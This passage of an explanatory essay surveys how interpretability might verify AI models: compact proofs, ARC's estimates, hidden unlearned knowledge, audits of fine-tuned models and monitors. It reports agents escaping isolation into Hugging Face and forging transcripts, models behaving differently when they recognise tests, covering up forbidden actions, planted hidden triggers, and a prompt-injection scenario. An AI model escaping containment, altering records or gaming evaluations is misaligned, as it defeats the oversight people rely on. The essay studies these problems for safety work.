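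The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is safe. If a model gives a dangerous answer throughout the region, a faithful circuit reproduces it. If someone has trained a traffic-sign network to misread any sign with a yellow sticker, a certified circuit can lack the components that respond to the sticker, because the sticker changes some pixels by far more than 0.001.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of certificate, which guarantees that the circuit a search finds stays the same when someone edits the examples. The method runs the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps a component only if it appears in nearly all the results. If each example has a 90% chance of deletion and the required share is 95%, the paper's formula guarantees, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, that the decision about a component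 survives any five additions, removals or substitutions of examples. On ImageNet pictures and GPT-2, the resulting circuits were smaller and often more accurate. However, the guarantee covers the stability of the search, not the circuit's agreement with the model, so a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would still pass.

A certified circuit also does not reduce the computation needed to verify the model, because the verifier has to analyse the joined network, which contains the whole model plus the circuit. Hadad and colleagues' method does produce a more trustworthy explanation, but a regulator who only wants to know whether a score stays below 10 would usually do better to run the verifier on the model directly.

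## Proving performance from an explanation of the mechanism

A regulator could measure a small network's accuracy exactly by running it on every permitted input. Larger networks have too many possible inputs for this. Someone who understands how a network reaches its answers may be able to prove almost as precise a result with much less work, because they know which inputs the network treats alike.

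Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this idea into a test of explanations. A good explanation should yield a short proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number, and that number should be close to the true accuracy. Their proofs have two parts. One is a program $C$ that reads the weights $\theta$ and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that

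$$C(\theta) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for all weights } \theta .$$

Running $C$ on a particular network completes the proof for that network, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run measures the proof's length. A program that always returns 0 is fast but gives a useless bound, and trying every input gives the exact performance but is slow. Researchers use the explanation to design programs between these extremes. If the explanation is wrong, the program returns a lower number, but the proof is still sound because the inequality holds for all weights.

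### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, no multi-layer perceptrons, and about 8,300 parameters. The team trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The attention head gives most of its attention to the largest number. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of its position or the last number in the sequence. For the sequence 7, 8, 9, 5, the 9 gets about 72% of the attention, the 8 gets about 21%, and the 7 and 5 get the rest. The head then copies what it attends to, so the output score for 9 rises most. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and the largest of four random numbers is that small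 in roughly one sequence in 8,000. The separate, direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

### What each proof costs

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, sequences. A second proof checks fewer cases by using the fact that attention produces a weighted average. The model must be right on 7, 8, 9, 5 if it is right on simpler sequences that keep the 9 and the final 5 and contain at most one other value, such as 7, 7, 9, 5 and 8, 8, 9, 5. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequences are, whereas brute force would need about 10¹⁸ runs for sequences of ten numbers.

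Proofs that need less computation also use the fact that attention increases with the size of the number. Since numbers well below the largest get little attention, the program can group them and assume the worst case in the group every time. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Simplified sequences ("cubic") | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
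| Small numbers grouped ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores approximated | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper approximations of attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than 5 percentage points lower. It still leaves about 790,000 sequences unproved, although the average model fails on only about 13,000. The approximations in the last two rows save few or no operations at this model size, but would save more in larger models.

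The averaging trick shows how knowledge of the mechanism improves a bound. Suppose one quantity is 10 when the largest number is even and −10 when it is odd, and a second quantity is the reverse. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −20. If the researchers know that both quantities depend mainly on the largest number, they can add the parts that depend on it before finding the minimum, and so avoid most of this underestimate.

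Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. To measure understanding, they counted the values someone would still need to measure to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the explanation's structure was right. A lower count means more understanding. The count was about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² to 2¹³ for the sub-cubic variants, so shorter proofs were associated with more understanding.

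Bounds also tended to be tighter when the explanation behind the proof was more accurate. Several sub-cubic proofs assume that a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", accounts for the attention scores. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models in which this pattern was more dominant. In the group with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance explained 41% of the variation in the bound.

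### Compounding structureless errors

The short proofs lose accuracy mainly because the explanation is incomplete. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After the researchers remove the strongest patterns from each matrix, the remainder looks like noise. They have no explanation for it, so the proof has to allow for the most damaging form it could take.

In the model studied most closely, the remainder changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder is harmless. But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid. The table shows the bounds that other methods give. Its last column divides each bound by 7 to express it as a gap between two input numbers.

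| Method | Bound on the remainder | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product and bound the rest row by row | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply everything out, but use only the most the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bound all four matrices row by row, without multiplying them | 97 | 14 |
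| Multiply the matrices' overall sizes (the root of the sum of squared entries) | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, the proof can't rule out that a number 14 below the largest gets as much attention as the largest. In one comparison, switching from partly multiplied matrices to the row-by-row method lowered the proved accuracy of this model from 64% to 29%, although the model itself hadn't changed.

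The gap is so large because noise mostly cancels, but a worst-case bound can't assume that it does. If 10,000 terms are each 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. If they all had the same sign, it would be 100. Proving that the sum is small requires checking the signs or knowing why the terms cancel. Interval bounds get looser with every layer for a similar reason.

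Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the noise cancels. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross called this one of the biggest obstacles to proofs about larger models. He was advising projects that try to fine-tune networks until the noise is small enough for a proof. Such training would make a model easier to verify, although nobody yet knows how much performance the model would lose.

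### Proofs about group operations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a disputed explanation. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to predict that single rearrangement from the other two. Two earlier teams had studied such networks and proposed different algorithms.

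Wu and colleagues found a symmetry that both teams had missed. In an idealised version of the network, a candidate answer's score depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. A single run therefore gives the margin by which the right answer wins for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements the network can receive. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones on each pair. If the right answer wins by 10 and the difference is at most 6, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be 12, the pair doesn't count towards the bound.

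This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but almost nothing for about half. The team found that many of the networks where it failed departed from the explanation in specific ways, for example by lacking some of the neurons that the explanation requires. For the 55 networks without these departures, the average lower bound on accuracy was 91.7%.

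One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network, although it did describe real properties of the neurons. Its proponents had tested it by intervening on activations, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where that explanation couldn't be right. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than those interventions. A bound of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound is for one, because the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the explanation into a proof.

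Yip and colleagues (2024) studied networks that do modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. According to Wu and colleagues, the neurons together approximate an integral, which let Yip's team bound the network's error in linear time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging mechanistic explanations from any source, because they measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. But the proofs by Gross's and Wu's teams cover only one-layer networks, on tasks with so few inputs that checking every one is still possible.

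### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross's project, has concluded that proofs won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact, including accidental ones, and that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although the digits look random and there is no known reason for zeros to be more or less common.

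ARC therefore starts by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Under this assumption, the best guess is that one tenth of π's digits are zeros, and anyone who finds a pattern can revise that guess. ARC calls such an argument a heuristic explanation. For the largest-number transformer, ARC's heuristic explanation approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them, and the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

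Without a proof, ARC needs another way to judge an explanation, and it counts how much surprise remains, in bits. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output could equally have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit. Since an OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, the total falls to

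$$1 + 256 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107 \text{ bits}.$$

The bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. Checking that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require explanations to be proofs.

Since 2025, ARC has used a more practical standard. *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, an estimate based on the network's mechanism can be at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

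The strongest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of a multi-layer perceptron without running it on any inputs. For a single ReLU whose input follows a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many inputs, so its total also roughly follows a bell curve. The method tracks the means and correlations from layer to layer, along with corrections for departures from the bell curve. It ignores corrections beyond a chosen order, on the assumption that there is no further structure.

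The researchers proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width when the required error is small enough. In tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same number of operations. The advantage fell to 10 to 100 times with four hidden layers, and it disappeared with eight at the highest order of correction they tried. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but other steps take up most of the running time in the current code.

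### Very rare outputs

ARC cares about such estimates mainly because of rare catastrophes. Sampling is almost useless for an event too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

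Methods that used a model's internals already beat naive sampling in an earlier phase of the work, which Jacob Hilton of ARC describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested their newer method on random networks whose output is 1 if a certain value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They compared it with sampling 5,695 inputs, which takes a similar amount of computation. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, sampling was worse than always guessing zero, while their method's typical error was under 30%. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

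A developer could also train on such an estimate. Ordinary training may never sample a rare catastrophe, in which case the model learns nothing about it, but an estimate of its probability has a gradient even if the catastrophe never occurs in training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested the general idea by training a small network to imitate another without samples. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method is reliable only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

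Trained networks are a serious obstacle. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of tiny trained models, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had failed to understand one with 432 parameters, and said that even matching random sampling on it would be a major breakthrough. Gross and colleagues could prove results about a transformer with 8,300 parameters because they only needed a lower bound on its accuracy, while ARC wants an explanation that accounts for a model's actual accuracy, including its mistakes.

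*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, says that ARC hopes to monitor training, record each structure as the model acquires it, and use these records to improve the estimate. But it also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### What an estimate gives up

A proved lower bound on accuracy may be loose, but the true accuracy is never below it, whereas an estimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, but if they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. The error would go unnoticed unless someone realised that the conditions were connected. ARC's results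 limit the average error over many networks, so the error for a particular network can still be large. Training a model to lower the estimate would also favour models for which the estimate is too low, just as training against a probe can favour models whose bad behaviour the probe misses.

The estimate is also harder for an outsider to check. ARC expects its explanations to be written in a formal language, to be perhaps as large as the network, and to be no easier for a person to understand than the weights. The estimating program doesn't verify the explanation either. *Competing with sampling* argues that the developer can still rely on the explanation because it comes from a procedure that follows the training run, but this doesn't reassure a customer who doesn't trust the developer. ARC considers a version with verifiable explanations but doesn't expect it to be feasible in practice,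 because it would multiply the computing time by the size of the network's description.

Inspecting the finished weights might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, an auditor who saw only the weights would learn nothing useful about its mechanism. This is one of ARC's reasons for watching the training, so a regulator who wanted to rely on ARC's estimates would probably need trustworthy records of the training run as well as the weights.

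### Proofs written by AI

AI systems can now write long proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Gross's and Wu's teams worked out their proofs themselves, so we can only infer what AI would change about compact proofs.

Using AI for this work would clearly save labour. People had to invent the 100 sub-cubic variants and justify the shortcuts in them, and the paper only sketches the proofs of several of the theorems behind them. An AI system could write these proofs out in full for a machine to check, so the customer would no longer have to trust the mathematicians. It could also try far more explanations of the same network than a research team can.

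Checking a proof doesn't show whether its theorem is the one people need. The cubic proof is about the model's average accuracy over all sequences of four numbers, each equally likely. If users mostly enter numbers that are close together, mistakes may be more common. In 19, 19, 20, 19, for example, the 20 gets only about half of the attention. The model's accuracy for these users could be well below 95% without contradicting the theorem. A theorem about how often a chatbot gives harmful advice would also need a formal definition of such advice.

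AI also can't find a short proof if none exists. The brute-force program for a language model is easy to write, but it would never finish, even for very short texts. If the noise in a network cancels for no describable reason, any proof may have to work through the cancellation term by term. Tools that shorten Lean proofs wouldn't help much, because most of a compact proof's length is calculation on the weights rather than mathematical argument.

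Nobody yet knows how often short proofs exist for larger networks. AI might find structure that people have missed, as Wu and colleagues did when the earlier explanation gave a bound of 0%. If AI finds a short proof for a network with many layers, anyone can check it. Repeated failure would support ARC's pessimism, but it wouldn't show that no such proof exists.

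## From explained circuits to claims about a whole model

Suppose researchers find the circuit that makes a language model refuse 200 requests for help with breaking into computer networks. A regulator wants assurance that the model never gives such help. The circuit is useful evidence for that claim, but it falls short of proving it in six ways.

| Step | What the circuit study covers | What the claim "never" requires |
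|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The components in one circuit | Every component that could affect the answer |
| Interaction | The circuit working as described | The circuit working alongside all the others |
| Unseen inputs | 200 requests | Every request a user could write |
| Absence | A model that refuses | A model that nobody can get to help |
| Changing weights | One version of the model | Every version in use |
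| Agents | One response at a time | Long series of actions, with tools and memory |

A proof about the whole model would justify the first four steps at once, but current proofs only cover small networks. For large models, researchers have to justify each step with weaker evidence.

### How much of the computation is explained

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, explains single responses of a large model. The researchers train a second network to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons using features that people can label. For one prompt, they then trace which features strengthened which others in producing the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and that even those explanations captured a small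 fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, the imitation of an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

Sparse autoencoders also leave a lot out. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit that runs through several layers requires several such replacements, which may do more damage.

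The usual way of reporting these results makes them look better than they are. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 with its original activations, 2.2 with the reconstruction in their place, and 10 with zeros in their place. The reconstruction has "recovered" (10 − 2.2) / (10 − 2.0), or 97.5%, of the loss. But the model performs so badly with zeros that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 0.2 increase in loss may be the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one.

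Newer results for individual neurons are much more favourable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B (apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a second Goodfire post, which reports that deleting the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a large model's loss by only 2.9%.

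None of these percentages measures how much of a model's computation people understand. A label for a neuron describes when it fires or what it contributes, but the model's answer depends on how thousands of neurons combine. Average loss can also barely change when a model fails completely on rare inputs. If a deletion raises the loss from 2 to 12 on one token in a million and changes nothing else, the average rises by 0.00001. A regulator could therefore learn nothing from the average about a rare and dangerous behaviour.

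### How explanations combine

Errors add up when an explanation has several steps. Suppose a behaviour takes ten steps, and researchers have an explanation of each step that is right on 90% of inputs. If the errors are independent, the whole explanation is right on

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

or about 35% of inputs. To get back to 90%, each step would need an explanation that is right about 99% of the time.

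The errors may not be independent. If all ten explanations fail on the same inputs, the whole explanation still works on 90% of inputs. If each fails on a different tenth, some step is wrong on every input. Testing each step separately can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also have to test the whole chain. The calculation also slightly overstates how often the whole explanation fails, because a mistake about one step doesn't always change the predicted answer.

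Components can interact in ways that tests of single components miss, for example when one attention head can take over another's function. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) lists this kind of self-repair among the main obstacles to understanding a whole model. Testing pairs of components would reveal such backups, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

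Two circuits that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. One might follow instructions that appear in a document, and another might send emails when the user asks. A model with both could read a malicious web page and email the user's files to a stranger. Someone with accurate explanations of both circuits would miss this risk unless they also examined what happens when one feeds the other.

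### Inputs that nobody tested

An explanation found on one set of texts may not hold on another. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, James Henry (2026) recalls that researchers in 2021 found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to represent one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. Henry, who builds probes for language models, says he would test his own for this problem first.

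This is also the main criticism of Goodfire's neuron results. testingthewaters asks which texts they come from, because researchers want explanations mainly for situations nobody has seen before. The post suggests testing five kinds of text:

- patterns that the model has to work out from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated game
- nonsense made of random words
- rare tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
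- system prompts and other documents that training has given special weight
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt. Labelling a neuron as one that fires on mentions of the Titanic adds no information, because anyone reading the prompt can already see whether the Titanic is mentioned.

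The 200 test requests may all be direct questions, and the refusal circuit may respond to features that direct questions share. A jailbreak that hides the request for hacking help in a story or a cipher may not activate those features. The model would then help, even though the explanation of the circuit would still be correct.

### Changed behaviour does not establish absence

Developers sometimes use training called unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They normally check the result by asking the model questions about the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside publicly available models trained this way and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

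The models were meant to forget the cybersecurity knowledge tested by WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), says that some of them scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

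The neurons showed that training had produced the low scores in two ways. In some models, including those trained with the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the computation. In others, including those trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer seems to form about halfway through the layers and is then suppressed near the output. Training had made a group of neurons that are active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with TAR.

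Interventions confirmed that the knowledge was still in the models. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some suppressed answers rank first again. With two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the model's activations on cybersecurity questions in one main direction. Removing that direction increased the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

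The K-FADE and CUT results suggest that the count of 14 is too low. Before the intervention, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so they would have counted among the nine that seemed to have forgotten. The better test was also misleading, and only an intervention on the activations showed that most of the knowledge remained. Someone may find a similar intervention for the models that still appear to have forgotten.

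An explanation that covers 96% of the neurons in a model of this size could still miss everything that determines whether the model reveals dangerous knowledge. If 2% to 4% of the neurons were not understood, as in Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, that would be roughly 9,000 to 18,000 neurons, hundreds of times as many as the researchers needed to change.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without examining models' internals. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed the standard tests of forgetting but revealed the information when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that could not be deduced from the first set. Accuracy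 on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

Unlearning has some value even when it only hides knowledge, because it makes that knowledge harder to reach. A company that runs a model on its own servers might reasonably claim that unlearning makes dangerous answers rarer for ordinary users. It could not claim that the model is safe to publish, because anyone who downloads the weights could recover the hidden knowledge by fine-tuning them or changing a few dozen neurons.

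One successful intervention is enough to prove that a model has some piece of knowledge, but proving that the knowledge is absent requires ruling out every place it could be and every way of getting it out, which takes a nearly complete explanation of the model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies unlearning in small networks where researchers can read each concept from the weights and so check directly which ones remain. Nobody can do this for a large language model. Nanda therefore expects interpretability to be able to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

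### Weights that keep changing

A finding that something is absent from a model can also go out of date. Deeb and Roger recovered the forgotten facts by training the model on related ones, and ordinary fine-tuning might do the same by accident. Developers release new versions of their models, and customers fine-tune them. Each version needs new evidence, because a certificate covers only the weights it was made for and existing monitors can fail after further training.

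A fine-tuned model would be easier to check if researchers could examine only what fine-tuning had changed. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons whose functions were already set in pretraining. If so, someone who understands the original model's neurons may be able to see what fine-tuning did by comparing each neuron before and after.

They tested this with blind audits of 68 fine-tuned models. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a habit of reward hacking, and 10 had none. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received no information about the training and examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools.

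| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| All of these, and readings from neurons | 75% |

One model was trained to talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. This is the best evidence here that a model's internals can reveal behaviour that appears only on untested inputs.

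A quarter of these audits still failed. The researchers also knew what each model was hiding, and a second copy of Claude marked the answers against the training descriptions. In a real audit, nobody has a description of the hidden behaviour to check the answers against. Fine-tuning for one narrow behaviour probably also leaves a clearer trace than months of training on many objectives. The auditor also needs the earlier version of the weights for comparison.

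### Agents with tools and memory

A circuit usually explains how a model produces its next token after a given text. An agent produces thousands of tokens, and in between it runs programs, reads web pages and receives messages. Nanda and colleagues say that repeated sampling, long interactions and tools make the algorithm much more complicated than a single pass through the network.

Part of the algorithm may also be outside the network. If an agent writes a plan to a file on Monday and carries it out on Tuesday, the weights and activations on Tuesday don't explain where the plan came from. Several agents can also divide a task. One might look for passwords and leave them in a shared folder, and another might use them. Each agent's activations could look fairly ordinary, even though the agents have together broken into a system.

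In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. According to Henry, they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used, but no readings of internal activity. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had successfully altered passages, all of them small, and couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. OpenAI said the main model was not available even to its own researchers, so nobody could examine it afterwards.

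A record of the agents' activations would have been useful here, since an agent can't edit it as easily as a transcript. But it would not have been enough to support a claim about what such agents will never do, which also depends on which systems they can reach, what they can store and whether they can communicate. Limits on these are often easier to check than claims about the model, because someone can inspect the permissions and network connections. The July agents were supposed to be isolated, though, so these limits need testing too.

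### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a safety problem, find a task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. Their two main reasons were that models had started to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested, and that work towards a complete account had made disappointing progress.

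Sparse autoencoders were a large part of that disappointment. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured success by how well they reconstructed activations, without knowing how small the error had to be for the results to be useful. The remaining error "shows no signs of going away". The team had also predicted that probes using only a few autoencoder features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still find the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

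The team's main example is from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but in more than 80 its output mentioned that the scenario might be a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. They found some of these using only a pair of sentences, one presenting a scenario as fictional and the other as real. When they steered the model away from these directions, its output mentioned tests less often, and with some of the directions it took the misaligned action in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

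Henry adds that most settings gave rates between 0% and 5%, and that even the highest rate was below the previous model's 11%, which makes the result less alarming. Anthropic's researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The intervention still showed that the score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test, even though the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete.

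Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still studies how models think and generalise.

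One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the explanation often depends on what the model was representing when it acted.

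Anthropic now runs monitors in production that use readings of a model's internal activity. Lindsey's team says these monitors can catch problems that others miss, but are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence. Tools that translate activations into text are an important part of this work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

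Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The tool's descriptions are easy to read and so easy to believe, but training rewards them for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the tool can invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by checking their main findings with other methods, which is practical when investigating a few cases but much harder for a monitor that reads millions of responses.

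Neither laboratory says that full understanding is impossible. The DeepMind team calls it "one bet among several" and wants its supporters to show results on practical tasks. Nanda is more pessimistic about the robust guarantees that some people want. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he can't see "a realistic world" in which people understand enough of a model's complexities to give such guarantees.

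### The case for full understanding

Critics of the pragmatic turn think it will make such an understanding less likely. One commenter on the DeepMind post points out that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have achieved little if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replies that most progress comes from small practical improvements. The critics have a point about verification, because a better monitor can lower the risk from a model, but showing that the model never does something requires an account of everything that could make it do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier called working out how models operate "a task of overriding importance" in an essay on his website.

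One way to get a complete explanation is to train models that are easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI, describes models trained so that nearly all their weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million possible connections between them, so at that sparsity about 1,000 would remain, or one per neuron, which is few enough for a person to follow. For simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

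Sparse weights might also make proofs easier. Earlier compact proofs gave weak results largely because they had to allow for many small, unexplained weights all adding up in the worst direction, and a sparse model has far fewer of them. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the ones built so far are tiny. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for frontier models. A small sparse model could still be useful for a narrow job, such as approving or blocking a larger model's actions.

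Goodfire argues that ordinary models were never as tangled as researchers believed. The field gave up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, which researchers generally attributed to superposition. Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. The famous early examples of such neurons came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After he added later improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for all kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

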